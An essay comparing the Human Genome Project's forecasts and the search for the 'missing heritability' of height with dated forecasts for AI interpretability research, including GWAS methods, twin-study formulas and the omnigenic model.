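### What "complete" meant in 2000, 2003 and 2022

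Scientists have announced the completion of the human genome several times. In June 2000 the public project had mapped fragments covering 97 percent of the genome and sequenced 85 percent of that, which it called a working draft. The version it published the following year was 90 percent complete and had 150,000 gaps, according to *Why sequence the genome of every species?*, a review written 25 years later.

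In April 2003, less than two weeks before the fiftieth anniversary of the paper on the double helix, the project declared the sequence finished, meeting a deadline that Clinton had set in 2000. The next month Collins (2003), in *The Future of Genomics*, told Congress that the project had completed all its goals. Those goals included an accuracy of at least 99.99 percent but did not require sequencing every letter. The 2003 sequence covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes, or about 92 percent of the whole genome, and still had several hundred gaps.

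The missing 8 percent was mostly long repetitive stretches, including the regions around the middle of each chromosome. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, at that time rarely more than 1,000 letters, and a computer put the pieces in order by matching their overlaps. If a pattern repeats for a million letters, thousands of pieces look nearly the same, and the computer can't determine where each belongs. Later machines could read tens of thousands of letters at once, enough to distinguish the repeats. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international group of researchers, used them to produce the first gapless human sequence, published in 2022. That sequence lacked a Y chromosome because the cells it came from had none. The consortium published a complete Y in 2023.

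None of this has a counterpart in neural networks, where full readout comes free with training and nobody has had to forecast it.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

Two more forecasts followed those of 1999 and 2000. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". In *Yours will follow!* (2008), a press notice about the publication of James Watson's genome, Science in Public promised personal genomes within a decade for about a thousand dollars, compared with the few hundred thousand that Watson's had cost.

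| Forecast | Source | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft of at least 90 percent of the sequence | Collins, 1999 | Spring 2000 | Slightly late |
| Virtually error-free sequence | Clinton, in the White House remarks, 2000 | Spring 2003 | Met, except for the repetitive regions |
| Anyone can learn their genetic risk of common illnesses | Collins, at the White House briefing, 2000 | 2010 | Companies sold such tests, but the predictions were poor |
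| Genetic prediction in mainstream medicine | Collins and McKusick, 2001 | About 2011 | Missed, apart from some rare conditions and a few drugs |
| A personal genome for about $1,000 | Science in Public, 2008 | 2018 | Met, give or take a year |
| Complete transformation of treatment | Collins, at the White House briefing, 2000 | 2015 to 2020 | Missed, apart from some cancers and a few inherited diseases |

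The forecasts about reading DNA did well because reading has a unit of progress, the letter, and researchers knew how many letters they were getting through. By June 2000 the public project could sequence 1,000 letters a second. At that rate, one pass through the genome takes

$$\frac{3.1\times10^{9}\ \text{letters}}{1{,}000\ \text{letters per second}} = 3.1\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 36\ \text{days}$$

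and the project had to read each stretch several times over, which multiplies the time by a known amount. The rate was also rising quickly. The public database GenBank took 16 years to collect its first billion letters and 15 months to collect its second. A planner could extend such figures a few years ahead with fair confidence. Nobody had a similar rate for discovering what genes do.

Geneticists did not know how many genes humans had. Gilbert estimated 100,000 to 300,000 in an early article, Collins said about 80,000 in 1999, and Venter said about 50,000 on the day of the announcement. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, about as many as a roundworm. Having fewer genes to study should have made the task easier in one way, but the low count also meant that much of the difference between a worm and a person lay in how cells control their genes, which biologists understood less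 well than the genes themselves.

The undated promises can't be scored as failures. Venter said only that there was a potential for cancer deaths to reach zero within his audience's lifetimes, and some of that audience are still alive. Cancer still killed about 1,700 Americans a day in 2025, by the American Cancer Society's estimate, although the death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke.

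Other goals had a clear standard but no deadline. Collins (2003) proposed in *Future Directions in Genetic and Genomic Research* that geneticists should next bring the cost of sequencing a genome below $1,000, identify every functional element in it and build a computational model of the cell. Geneticists have reached the first goal but, as Bickmore's complaint about missing enhancers shows, not the other two.

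### The verdicts after ten and twenty-five years

*Nature* invited Collins and Venter to look back on the tenth anniversary. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) maintained that the promise was real and that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do later. He conceded that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest" (quoted in Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?*). Venter thought the challenges facing researchers were "at least as daunting" as ten years earlier (reported in Dean (2010), *Daunting challenges ahead for genetics*).

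Collins also pushed back his forecast. In 2000 he had expected treatment to be transformed between 2015 and 2020. In March 2010 he told HealthDay, in *Human genome turns 10* (2010), that most of the revolution lay in the next 10 to 20 years, between 2020 and 2030. In an anniversary commentary, *A genome story*, he was even less specific, hoping for a growing list of benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes". In August 2010 he said many early predictions had been "prematurely hyped", according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010).

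Collins had a better claim to success on genetic tests. According to a sceptical blog post, *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), he had kept his old slides and could check exactly what he had predicted. His forecasts included predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions, and ways to reduce the risk for several of them. By 2010 companies were selling tests for more than a dozen conditions, so the forecast about tests was correct if it meant only that people could buy them.

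Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, described a study of whether the tests told people anything useful. Nina Paynter and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston checked whether 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease could have forecast the disease among 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants had no predictive value, and asking about family history worked better, so John, the patient from 1999, would have learned more about his risk of heart disease from his father's death than from his cheek swab.

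Wade concluded that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in knowing where to look for the causes of common disease. By then they had completed nearly 400 genome-wide association studies, each costing several million dollars. These studies search the genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease. They had linked about 850 places in the genome to disease, but for most diseases these places accounted for only a small part of the inherited risk. Geneticists call the unexplained part missing heritability.

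The critics of 2010 made mistakes too. Wade reported that some geneticists feared many of the 850 links were statistical illusions. Most links of this kind have since held up in much larger studies. Eric Lander, a leader of the effort to catalogue common variants, already considered the approach vindicated, but when asked whether treatments would follow, he said, "The only intellectually honest answer is that there's no way to know."

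Recent judgements are still mixed. In 2025, Sloan counted the genome among his dashed hopes. *Why sequence the genome of every species?* is much more enthusiastic and describes the present as "the early phase of a genomic revolution", roughly as Collins did in 2010. People can call any unfinished revolution early, so the phrase doesn't indicate when this one will end.

### From a gene to a treatment

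Collins and his colleagues needed about ten years to find the gene for cystic fibrosis. In 2000 he estimated that a junior researcher with the new database could find it in a couple of weeks. That was an improvement, but most of the work came after finding the gene, as the dates for four well-known cases show.

| Disease or trait | Gene or mutation found | First approval of a treatment built on it | Years between |
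|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 1957, as a change in one building block of the protein haemoglobin | 2023, exa-cel, a gene-editing therapy | 66 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 1989, the CFTR gene | 2012, ivacaftor, for a small minority of patients; 2019, a three-drug combination for most | 23 and 30 |
| High cholesterol | 2003, mutations in the gene PCSK9 | 2015, antibodies that block the PCSK9 protein | 12 |
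| Huntington's disease | 1993, the HTT gene | None that slows the disease by the end of 2025 | More than 32 |

Three of these discoveries came before the draft genome, so it can't explain all of their delays. The PCSK9 case was quick because some people are born with a variant that disables the gene. Researchers found that these people had low cholesterol, much less heart disease and no obvious ill effects, which gave drug companies good reason to think that blocking the protein would be useful and safe.

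In Huntington's disease, doctors can read the mutation and predict with near certainty that a person with a long enough version will become ill. They have long known which gene to act on, but they lack a safe way to reduce its harmful product throughout a living brain. In cystic fibrosis, chemists knew that the CFTR protein was faulty but had to find molecules that would help it work. In 1999 Collins mentioned sodium phenylbutyrate, a drug already sold for another purpose, as a promising candidate in clinical trials, but it did not become the treatment.

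Sickle cell disease took longest, and the genome project contributed directly near the end. The gene-editing therapy disables an enhancer of BCL11A, a gene that normally switches off fetal haemoglobin, the form babies have before birth. The sickle cell mutation remains, but the faulty adult haemoglobin does less harm once cells make the fetal form again. Geneticists linked BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 and 2008, about 15 years before regulators approved the therapy, through genome-wide association studies that required the genome sequence.

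Leon Rosenberg of Princeton and Huntington Willard of Duke replied to Wade that such intervals are normal. Major medical advances, including antibiotics and organ transplants, they wrote, usually reached patients 25 years or more after the underlying discovery. By that reasoning, the benefits of the 2000 draft should be expected from about 2025, and 2010 was too early to judge it. Their argument is reasonable, but it also counts against Collins, who knew how slowly medicine moves and still expected a complete transformation in 15 or 20 years. Rosenberg and Willard told scientific leaders to temper their optimism in public.

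Genome sequencing has already helped some patients a great deal. Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic Diagnosis of Rare Pediatric Disease in the United Kingdom and Ireland*, found a genetic diagnosis for about 41 percent of more than 13,000 children and adults with severe developmental disorders that doctors had been unable to explain. A diagnosis seldom leads to a cure, but it ends years of testing and tells parents the risk for a future child. Researchers also used the new sequence to compare tumours with healthy cells, and in 2002 they found that many melanomas have a mutation in a gene called BRAF. By 2011 American regulators had approved a drug against the resulting protein. Drugs aimed at the faulty genes in cancer cells already existed in 2000, when Clinton mentioned that some patients with leukaemia and breast cancer were receiving them in clinical trials. His claim that these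 drugs carried "little or no risk to healthy cells" was too hopeful.

The best evidence for a broad benefit comes from drug development. About a tenth of drug programmes that begin testing in people end in approval. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had the right gene, but hardly depended on how strongly the variant affected the disease. That makes sense, because a variant that changes cholesterol by a tiny amount can point to a protein that a drug can block almost completely. The same discovery can therefore be nearly useless for predicting who will fall ill but still valuable for treating the disease.

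### Dated forecasts for interpretability

At the end of Ho's interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, the host, Sonya Huang, asked him whether people would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. Ho thought they would, but perhaps not in those terms. He said the field might need a more fundamental idea of a network's units of computation. He then said that it would all be figured out in 2028, adding "hold me to this".

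A forecaster who expects to need a new basic concept has little to calculate a date from, since nobody can say how long it takes to have an idea. Ho said the field could keep improving one measure of progress, the share of a network's activity that researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they have extracted. But a good reconstruction shows only that the extracted concepts preserve the information, not that anyone has interpreted them correctly. Ho's field has no direct measure of its goal like the genome project's count of letters.

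Ho responded to the worry that networks will grow faster than anyone can study them by arguing that better models should also make better interpreters, since his company uses language models to work out what each extracted concept stands for. Geneticists in 2000 had no such help from the genome. This is a decent argument that interpretability could speed up, but it doesn't justify the 2028 date, and it depends on having some way to check the models' explanations.

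Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set a narrower target in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he gave it 5 to 10 years to become something like a brain scan for AI. He expected very powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 or 2027, so the 2027 target partly reflects when he thinks people will need the tools. Anthropic could test whether it has met the target by having one team plant faults in models and another try to find them, which its researchers had already begun to do. A high score would be encouraging, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. Neither this deadline nor Ho's has passed yet.

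Google DeepMind's interpretability team has already revised its aims. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of recognisable features, and said it would give them lower priority. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models almost completely. It would choose problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by how well they worked on measurable tasks. Nanda had told Wiblin earlier that year that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. His team gave up its original goal, or at least stopped organising its work around it, whereas Collins kept his goal when he revised his forecast in 2010 and gave himself more time.

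The record of forecasts in genetics gives some reason to discount Ho's date. Collins was running a large public project when he made his forecasts, and Ho was building a company whose value depends on his forecast. Both were experts with a reason to be hopeful in public. The genetics forecasts that came true were mostly about reading the sequence. Interpretability researchers never had to do the equivalent, so their forecasts are all of the kind that geneticists tended to get wrong.

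That comparison does not explain why the geneticists were wrong. Much of the delay in the treatment table came from chemistry, clinical trials and the difficulty of getting a drug into the right cells. Researchers who change a network face none of those obstacles, so slow progress on Huntington's disease, where the cause is clear, is poor evidence that networks will take decades to understand.

Paynter's test is more relevant because it required no drug. She had the variants and the women's medical histories, and the prediction still failed. The earlier studies may have been too small to find most of the variants that matter, which a larger study could fix. Alternatively, each variant may have too little effect, or much of the risk may depend on things that are not in the DNA, in which case no study of DNA could solve the problem.

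## Population studies and the heritability that could not be traced

Geneticists have tested the possible reasons Paynter's heart disease variants failed most thoroughly by studying height, which is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. Around 2010, twin studies put the heritability of height near 80 percent, but the known variants explained about 5 percent of the variation in height. Geneticists have since closed most of that gap, although nobody knows how most of the variants affect height.

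### Estimating heritability from twins

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Among adults of one sex, height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so its variance is about 49 cm². If heritability is 80 percent, genetic differences account for about 39 cm² of that variance.

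This does not mean that 80 percent of any one person's height comes from genes. Genes are the reason people grow two legs, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one through accident or illness. Heritability can also change without any change in DNA. If a country began to feed all its children equally well, diet would cause less of the variation in height, and the heritability of height would rise.

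Twins offer a way to separate genes from surroundings. Identical twins have the same DNA, and fraternal twins are on average half as alike genetically, but both kinds grow up in the same home at the same time. Let $A$ be the share of variance that comes from genes and $C$ the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common. The correlation $r$ between twins is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. Then

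$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $C$ and leaves half of $A$, so

$$A = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

Suppose the correlation in height is 0.90 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins. Heritability is twice the difference, or 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Shared surroundings account for another 0.10 of the variation, and the last 0.10 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. Twin studies in seven countries gave heritability estimates for height between 73 and 81 percent (Young, 2019, *Solving the missing heritability problem*).

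Because the formula doubles a difference, it also doubles any error in that difference. In Young's view, the most important assumption is that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike and this raises their correlation by 0.05, the heritability estimate rises by 0.10.

Interactions between genes cause a different error. Suppose that a share $I$ of the variance depends on particular pairs of variants, each of which does nothing without the other. Identical twins have all such pairs in common, whereas for fraternal twins the resemblance from pairs is only a quarter as strong. The formula then gives

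$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{3}{4}I\right) = A + 1.5\,I$$

so it counts the interactions one and a half times.

### How a genome-wide association study works

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter without examining any DNA. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, looks for the places in the genome responsible. Researchers measure a trait in a large group of people and use a chip to read several hundred thousand common variants in each person's DNA. For every variant, a computer counts how many copies of a given letter each person has, $x$ = 0, 1 or 2, and fits the line

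$$\text{height} = \mu + \beta x + e$$

where $\mu$ is the average height of people with no copies, $\beta$ is the average difference that goes with each extra copy, and $e$ is everything else. The researchers keep the variants whose $\beta$ is too far from zero to be luck. Since the genome contains roughly a million variants that vary independently of one another, they usually require a probability below $0.05/10^6 = 5\times10^{-8}$ that chance alone would produce so strong a result.

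*Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide Scans for Human Adult Stature Identifies Novel Loci* describes an early case. The researchers tested 299,216 variants in 12,611 British and Dutch adults, using a looser cut-off of 1 in 100,000 to pick out candidates. About three variants should have passed by chance, but 86 did. The researchers chose 52 variants to check in 4,275 more people, then tested 31 that still looked promising in a further 2,912.

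Those 86 variants lay in only 35 regions of the genome, because people inherit DNA in long stretches. Someone with a certain letter at one position usually has certain letters at the neighbouring positions too. If one variant affects height, dozens of its neighbours will be correlated with height without affecting it, and the variant that does affect it may not be on the chip. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, drew a window of 35,000 letters on each side of every variant they identified, because earlier work had estimated a chance of more than 80 percent that the causal variant lay inside it. A window of that size can contain several genes or none, and if it contains none, the causal variant may change an enhancer for a gene far outside it.

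A GWAS can also link a variant to a trait only because both are more common in people of one ancestry. In a study that mixed Chinese and American volunteers, for example, any variant more common in the Chinese volunteers would be linked to using chopsticks. Geneticists reduce this problem, called population stratification, by comparing people of similar ancestry and by adjusting for the main patterns of genetic similarity in the sample.

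A GWAS therefore reaches the second of the five levels only approximately. It shows roughly where the important parts of the genome are, but geneticists need other experiments to learn which letter in a region has the effect and what it does.

### Following height from 5 percent to 40

The first three association studies of height covered more than 50,000 people in total and found 54 places in the genome linked to height, which explained about 5 percent of the variation (*Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*). By 2011 geneticists had found more than 180 variants, which explained about 10 percent (*Identification, Replication, and Fine-Mapping of Loci Associated with Adult Height*). Here, a variant "explains" some of the variation if knowing it makes predictions of height slightly more accurate, whether or not anyone knows why.

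Arithmetic accounts for much of the shortfall. A variant that explains a share $q$ of the variance has about an even chance of passing the usual threshold in a study of $N$ people when

$$N q \approx 30$$

In a study of 50,000 people, a variant has to explain about 0.06 percent of the variance in a trait to have an even chance of reaching genome-wide significance. If most variants explain far less, a study of this size will miss nearly all of them, however many there are.

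Yang and colleagues (2010) found a way to estimate the combined effect of all the variants on a chip without working out which ones matter. They compared people who were not close relatives. Even strangers differ slightly in how much of their DNA happens to match, and a computer can calculate the similarity of any two people, $i$ and $k$, as

$$G_{ik} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{(x_{ij}-2p_j)(x_{kj}-2p_j)}{2p_j(1-p_j)}$$

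where $M$ is the number of variants, $x_{ij}$ is the number of copies of a letter that person $i$ has at variant $j$, and $p_j$ is how common that letter is. Matching on a rare letter raises the score more than matching on a common one. If each person's height $z$ is measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the variants simply add up, the average product of two people's heights should be

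$$\mathrm{E}[z_i z_k] = h^2 G_{ik}$$

The heritability $h^2$ is the slope of this line. If people who match slightly more are also slightly more alike in height, the slope is positive. The similarities between strangers are tiny, so the method needs many pairs, but 3,925 people form 7.7 million.

Yang's team used 294,831 variants from 3,925 Australians to estimate that common variants explain 44.9 percent of the variance in height, with a standard error of 8.4 points. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports almost the same figure, 44.7 percent, for adults of African ancestry. The variants on a chip are imperfect proxies for the causal ones, and correcting for this raised the Australian estimate to 54 percent, according to *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases*.

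The chips used in 2010 therefore already captured more than half of the heritability of height, but it was spread over variants whose effects were too small to identify individually. According to NHGRI (2019), Peter Visscher, who worked with Yang, told a meeting of the US genome institute that most heritability was undetected rather than missing. On that view, larger studies would find it.

Yengo and colleagues studied height in 5.4 million people, about three quarters of them of mainly European ancestry. They identified 12,111 variants, which explained 40 percent of the variance in height among Europeans outside the original study. A score using about 1.1 million variants, most of them too weak to pass the significance threshold individually, explained 45 percent. Since variants measured by genotyping chips had never been expected to explain much more, Yengo and colleagues called their map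 saturated for people of European ancestry.

An average variant on the list explains about 0.0033 percent of the variance in height. If the variant has a frequency of 30 percent in the population, each copy corresponds to a height difference of about 0.6 millimetres. By the rule above, a study would need about 900,000 people to have an even chance of finding it.

In people of other ancestries, the same variants explained only about 10 to 20 percent. Yengo's team found that the regions and effect sizes were similar across ancestries, so the biology is probably much the same. The percentage likely drops because the identified variants are mostly markers. Populations differ in which stretches of DNA are inherited together and in how common each letter is, so a variant that reliably accompanies the causal one in Europeans may not do so in West Africans.

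Even among Europeans, a predictor that explains 40 percent of the variance is not very precise. With a standard deviation of 7 cm, the typical error is

$$7\sqrt{1-0.40} \approx 5.4\ \text{cm}$$

compared with 7 cm for someone who ignores the DNA and guesses the average every time. About one person in three will be more than 5.4 cm taller or shorter than predicted. If a score explained the full 80 percent from the twin studies, its typical error would still be 3.1 cm. The average height of a person's parents explains about 44 percent, so after a search through 5.4 million people, DNA alone does about as well as a tape measure and two parents. Using both raises the figure to about 55 percent, because siblings have the same parents but different DNA.

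### Whole genomes and rare variants

Genotyping chips mostly measure variants that many people have. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so the variants with the largest effects may be ones that the chips leave out. Geneticists can infer some of these from nearby variants by using a reference set of fully sequenced genomes, and in 2015 this raised the estimated heritability of height to 56 percent. They had to sequence whole genomes to measure the rest.

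A preliminary version of the first such study, in 2019, put the heritability of height at 79 percent, almost exactly the estimate from twin studies. The published version, in 2022, put it at 68 percent, based on 25,465 people. The standard errors were 9 and 10 percentage points, so the two estimates are consistent with each other, but neither was precise enough to show whether any heritability was missing.

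In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 347,630 unrelated volunteers of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research project that holds DNA and health data from about half a million people. They estimated heritability for 34 traits and diseases using 40 million variants, including any found in more than 1 in 10,000 copies of the genome. They estimated the heritability of height at 70.9 percent, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

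They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same project. On average, the sequences captured 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, 68 percent through common variants and 20 percent through variants with a frequency below 1 percent. For 15 traits, including blood pressure and "bad" cholesterol, the two estimates did not differ significantly. A gap remained for height, where the estimate from relatives was 88.2 percent.

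The 88 percent comes from comparing whole genomes, as in Yang's method, which captures heritability without tracing it to individual variants. When Wainschtein's team searched for individual variants, they found 12,129 associations across the 34 traits. These explained on average 31 percent of the heritability from common variants and 11 percent of the heritability from rare ones. A few have large effects. One short deletion in the gene ASGR1, with a frequency of 0.8 percent, raises the level of a liver and bone enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations. It explains about 3 percent of the variance in that level, roughly a hundred times as much as a typical association.

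Variants in protein-coding DNA accounted for only 17 percent of the heritability. That is a large share for 0.7 percent of the variants, but the other 83 percent came from the rest of the genome, where the genetic code can't be used to work out what a variant does.

### Explanations for the missing part

Most of the heritability that was missing in 2010 comes from many variants with tiny effects, as Visscher and Yang proposed. The evidence is strong, since larger studies kept finding such variants, and the variants found in one group of people predicted height in another.

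Rare variants account for a smaller part, though geneticists have disagreed about how much. Kierczak, Rafati and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of rare whole-genome sequencing variants to plasma protein levels*, estimated that rare variants explain less than 4.3 percent of heritability. They studied 872 people from the far north of Sweden and estimated each variant's effect with software that predicts how damaging a change is. When they applied the method to the protein-coding DNA of UK Biobank volunteers, the figure for variants below 1 percent frequency was 8.5 percent. Wainschtein's team measured the link between rare variants and traits directly, in a sample 400 times as large, and attributed about 22 percent of the heritability in the sequences to rare variants. Their estimate deserves more weight, although choosing traits for which rare variants had a detectable effect may have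 inflated the average.

Young and others suspect that some of the missing heritability never existed because earlier estimates were too high. In *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability*, Zaitlen, Kraft and colleagues (2013) studied 38,167 Icelanders, whose family trees cover nearly the whole population. They measured how much DNA close and distant relatives had actually inherited from the same ancestors. Their heritability estimates averaged three quarters of the published ones. For height, they estimated 69 percent, compared with the published 80 percent.

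Zaitlen's team also tested whether gene interactions caused the extra resemblance, as Or Zuk, Eric Lander and colleagues had proposed in 2012 with their idea of "phantom heritability". Resemblance that depends on a pair of variants fades faster as relatives become more distant than resemblance from single variants, because relatives need to share both. Resemblance from shared surroundings fades in a different way. After comparing relatives from siblings to first cousins, the team concluded that surroundings, and not interactions, caused most of the extra resemblance. Genes certainly interact inside cells, but the effects of those interactions can still add up almost perfectly in a population, so this finding is weak evidence about how simple the biology is.

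Young argues that more sequencing cannot settle the matter while the statistical methods have faults. He worries mainly about rare variants. Two people who share one probably inherited it from a recent common ancestor, and such people often live near each other, eat similar food and go to similar schools. Researchers who compare strangers' genomes may then attribute the effects of living in a village to the variants common there. Adjusting for the main patterns of ancestry doesn't solve the problem, because each rare variant has its own small cluster of carriers.

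He prefers to use random differences in inheritance within families. Siblings share half of their parents' variants on average, but some pairs share slightly more or less by chance, and the parents do not know which pairs these are. If siblings who share more DNA are also more alike in height, the cause is almost certainly genetic. Young extended the idea to other relatives by measuring whether they share more or less DNA than their parents' relationship would predict. The differences in sharing are small, so a precise estimate from siblings requires hundreds of thousands of pairs. The table shows how much the estimate for height depends on the method.

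| People compared | Heritability of height | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and fraternal twins in seven countries | 73 to 81 percent | Reported by Young |
| Pairs of relatives in UK Biobank | 88 percent | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Icelanders, from siblings to distant relatives | 69 percent | Zaitlen and colleagues |
| Siblings who share more or less DNA by chance | 68 percent | Young |
| Icelandic relatives who share more or less DNA by chance | 55 percent | Young |
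| Whole genomes of unrelated people in UK Biobank | 71 percent | Wainschtein and colleagues |

The size of the gap therefore depends on which heritability estimate is used for comparison. The whole-genome estimate of 71 percent is 17 points below the estimate from relatives in UK Biobank and 9 points below a twin estimate of 80 percent, but 16 points above Young's estimate for Iceland.

Wainschtein's study also illustrates Young's argument. From the same genomes and the same heights, one standard method estimated heritability at 71 percent and another at 86. Tall people tend to marry tall people, so variants for tallness occur together, which affects the two methods differently. After the researchers corrected for this, the second figure fell to 70 percent. They also adjusted for where in Britain people were born, which partly addresses Young's worry about villages, though some of his clusters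 may be too small for this adjustment to catch.

Some of the remaining gap may come from DNA that no study has yet included. The study excluded the rarest variants from its main analysis, handled large rearrangements poorly, and used a reference sequence that lacks the 8 percent of the genome first completed in 2022. The authors say that interactions may also contribute, and that they do not know how much of the rest each cause explains.

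### Behaviour, illness and family surroundings

Estimates for behavioural traits are harder to interpret than those for height, because relatives help shape a person's environment. Parents with variants that favour staying in school may own more books and live near better schools. Their children grow up with these advantages and also inherit some of the variants. A GWAS will then link the variants to education even if they have no direct effect on the child. Geneticists call the effects of parents' variants through the child's environment indirect genetic effects, or genetic nurture.

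A polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants, could predict about 11 to 13 percent of the variation in years of education when Young wrote. Comparisons between siblings, who have the same parents, suggested that at least half of this predictive power came from genetic nurture, ancestry and the tendency of people with similar schooling to marry each other. Predictive power falls much less for height, where Yengo's variants explain 40 percent of the variance between unrelated people and about 33 percent between siblings.

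Wainschtein's team used sequences to estimate a heritability of 35 percent for education and 33 percent for fluid intelligence, which was measured by a short reasoning test. Estimates from relatives were about 41 percent for each. Both sequence estimates had been too high before the team adjusted for birthplace. The adjustment does not remove genetic nurture, so the figures for education are probably still inflated. Number of children had a heritability of only 15 percent, and sequences captured less than half of it. The traits for which the team could trace the least heritability to particular variants were mostly behavioural.

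But the difference isn't simply between body and mind. Body mass index depends on both, and in one of the largest studies of it, 941 variants explained only 6 percent of the variance, as Kierczak and colleagues note. For schizophrenia, common variants captured 24 percent of the variance, compared with an estimate of 60 to 65 percent from family trees, according to *Increased burden of ultra-rare structural variants*. A disease is harder to study than height because a sample of the general population contains few people who have it.

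*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, a commentary on the UK Biobank study, observes that both sides in the debate over heredity think the study has settled it but disagree about which side won. Sequences captured 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, so little of it was missing. But the average heritability across the 34 traits was only 28 percent, which supports the view that twin studies had overestimated heritability. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* also argues for this view, noting that three different methods in three sets of data all give an average near 30 percent. However, each average covers a different list of traits, and the same source warns that estimates for single traits are still uncertain.

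### The omnigenic model

By 2017 geneticists had found so many associations for so many traits that some began to ask whether a list of them would ever be informative. In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard of Stanford University proposed the omnigenic model as an explanation. In this model, core genes have a direct and understandable effect on a trait, as genes for building cartilage do on height. Peripheral genes are all the others that are active in the relevant cells. Genes affect one another's activity through dense networks, so a change to almost any active gene will slightly alter the activity of the core genes.

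Each peripheral gene has a very small effect, but there are many of them. If 20 core genes each explained 0.5 percent of the variance in a trait and 10,000 peripheral genes each explained 0.007 percent, the core genes would account for 10 percent of the variance and the peripheral genes for 70 percent. Most of the places a GWAS finds would then cause differences in the trait but reveal little about how the trait works. Boyle and his coauthors suggested looking for rare variants with large effects to find the core genes.

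In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018), Naomi Wray, Visscher and colleagues doubted that each disease has a limited set of core genes. They agreed that thousands of variants contribute to most traits, which quantitative geneticists had assumed for a century. But a diagnosis such as schizophrenia may cover several biological problems, and different combinations of genes may cause it in different patients. If so, searching for core genes could distract researchers from studying how the many small effects combine.

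Yengo's study allows a partial test of the more extreme idea that a large enough GWAS will implicate every gene, because the team repeated the analysis with samples of different sizes.

| People, at most | Variants identified | Share of the genome in the linked regions |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5 percent |
| 700,000 | 2,794 | 5.8 percent |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6 percent |
| 5.3 million | 12,111 | 21 percent |

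The share of the genome kept rising, as the extreme idea predicts. But the regions in the last row, about a fifth of the genome, contained essentially all of the heritability of height from common variants in Europeans. Regions around a matched set of random variants contained only 27 percent of it, about what their size would suggest. The height regions held no more than their expected share of the heritability of body mass index. The height variants clustered near 462 genes already known to cause skeletal growth disorders when damaged, and 25 of the variants were around a single gene, ACAN.

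These results count against the idea that everything matters equally, but not against the omnigenic model, which says only that genes active in the relevant cells matter. A fifth of the genome is a very large amount of DNA for one trait. It is spread across 7,209 separate regions, and the study did not establish which gene each region acts through.

The same comparison is more encouraging about general biology. The broad groups of genes linked to height, such as those involved in skeletal growth, were already visible with 130,000 people and hardly changed as the sample grew 40-fold. Geneticists learned early what kind of biology affects height, and used data from the next 5 million people to find where in the genome the relevant variants are.

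### What carries over to neural networks

Heritability describes why the members of a population differ. Llama 3.1 8B is a single individual, so its mistakes about 9.11 have no heritability, just as one woman's height has none. Researchers could create a population by retraining the network from many random starts, but a GWAS requires positions that match across individuals, and the weights of these copies would not line up. Weights do line up across models that different people have trained further from one published set. Each model would still have 8 billion weights, so a study of a thousand models would have 8 million weights for every model, whereas Yang's team had 75 variants for every person.

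Neural network researchers have less need for population studies than geneticists do, because they can change a weight and rerun the network, while geneticists have to rely on existing differences between people. They also don't have to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of a shared childhood, as twin researchers do with genes. The long dispute over inflated heritability estimates from twin studies is therefore a poor guide to how hard networks will be to understand.

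Studies of height show that researchers can account for variance without knowing the mechanism. Yang accounted for 45 percent of the variance in height without identifying the variants responsible. Yengo identified 12,111 variants but did not explain what they do. Ho's measure of progress, the share of a network's activity that researchers can reconstruct, has the same limitation.

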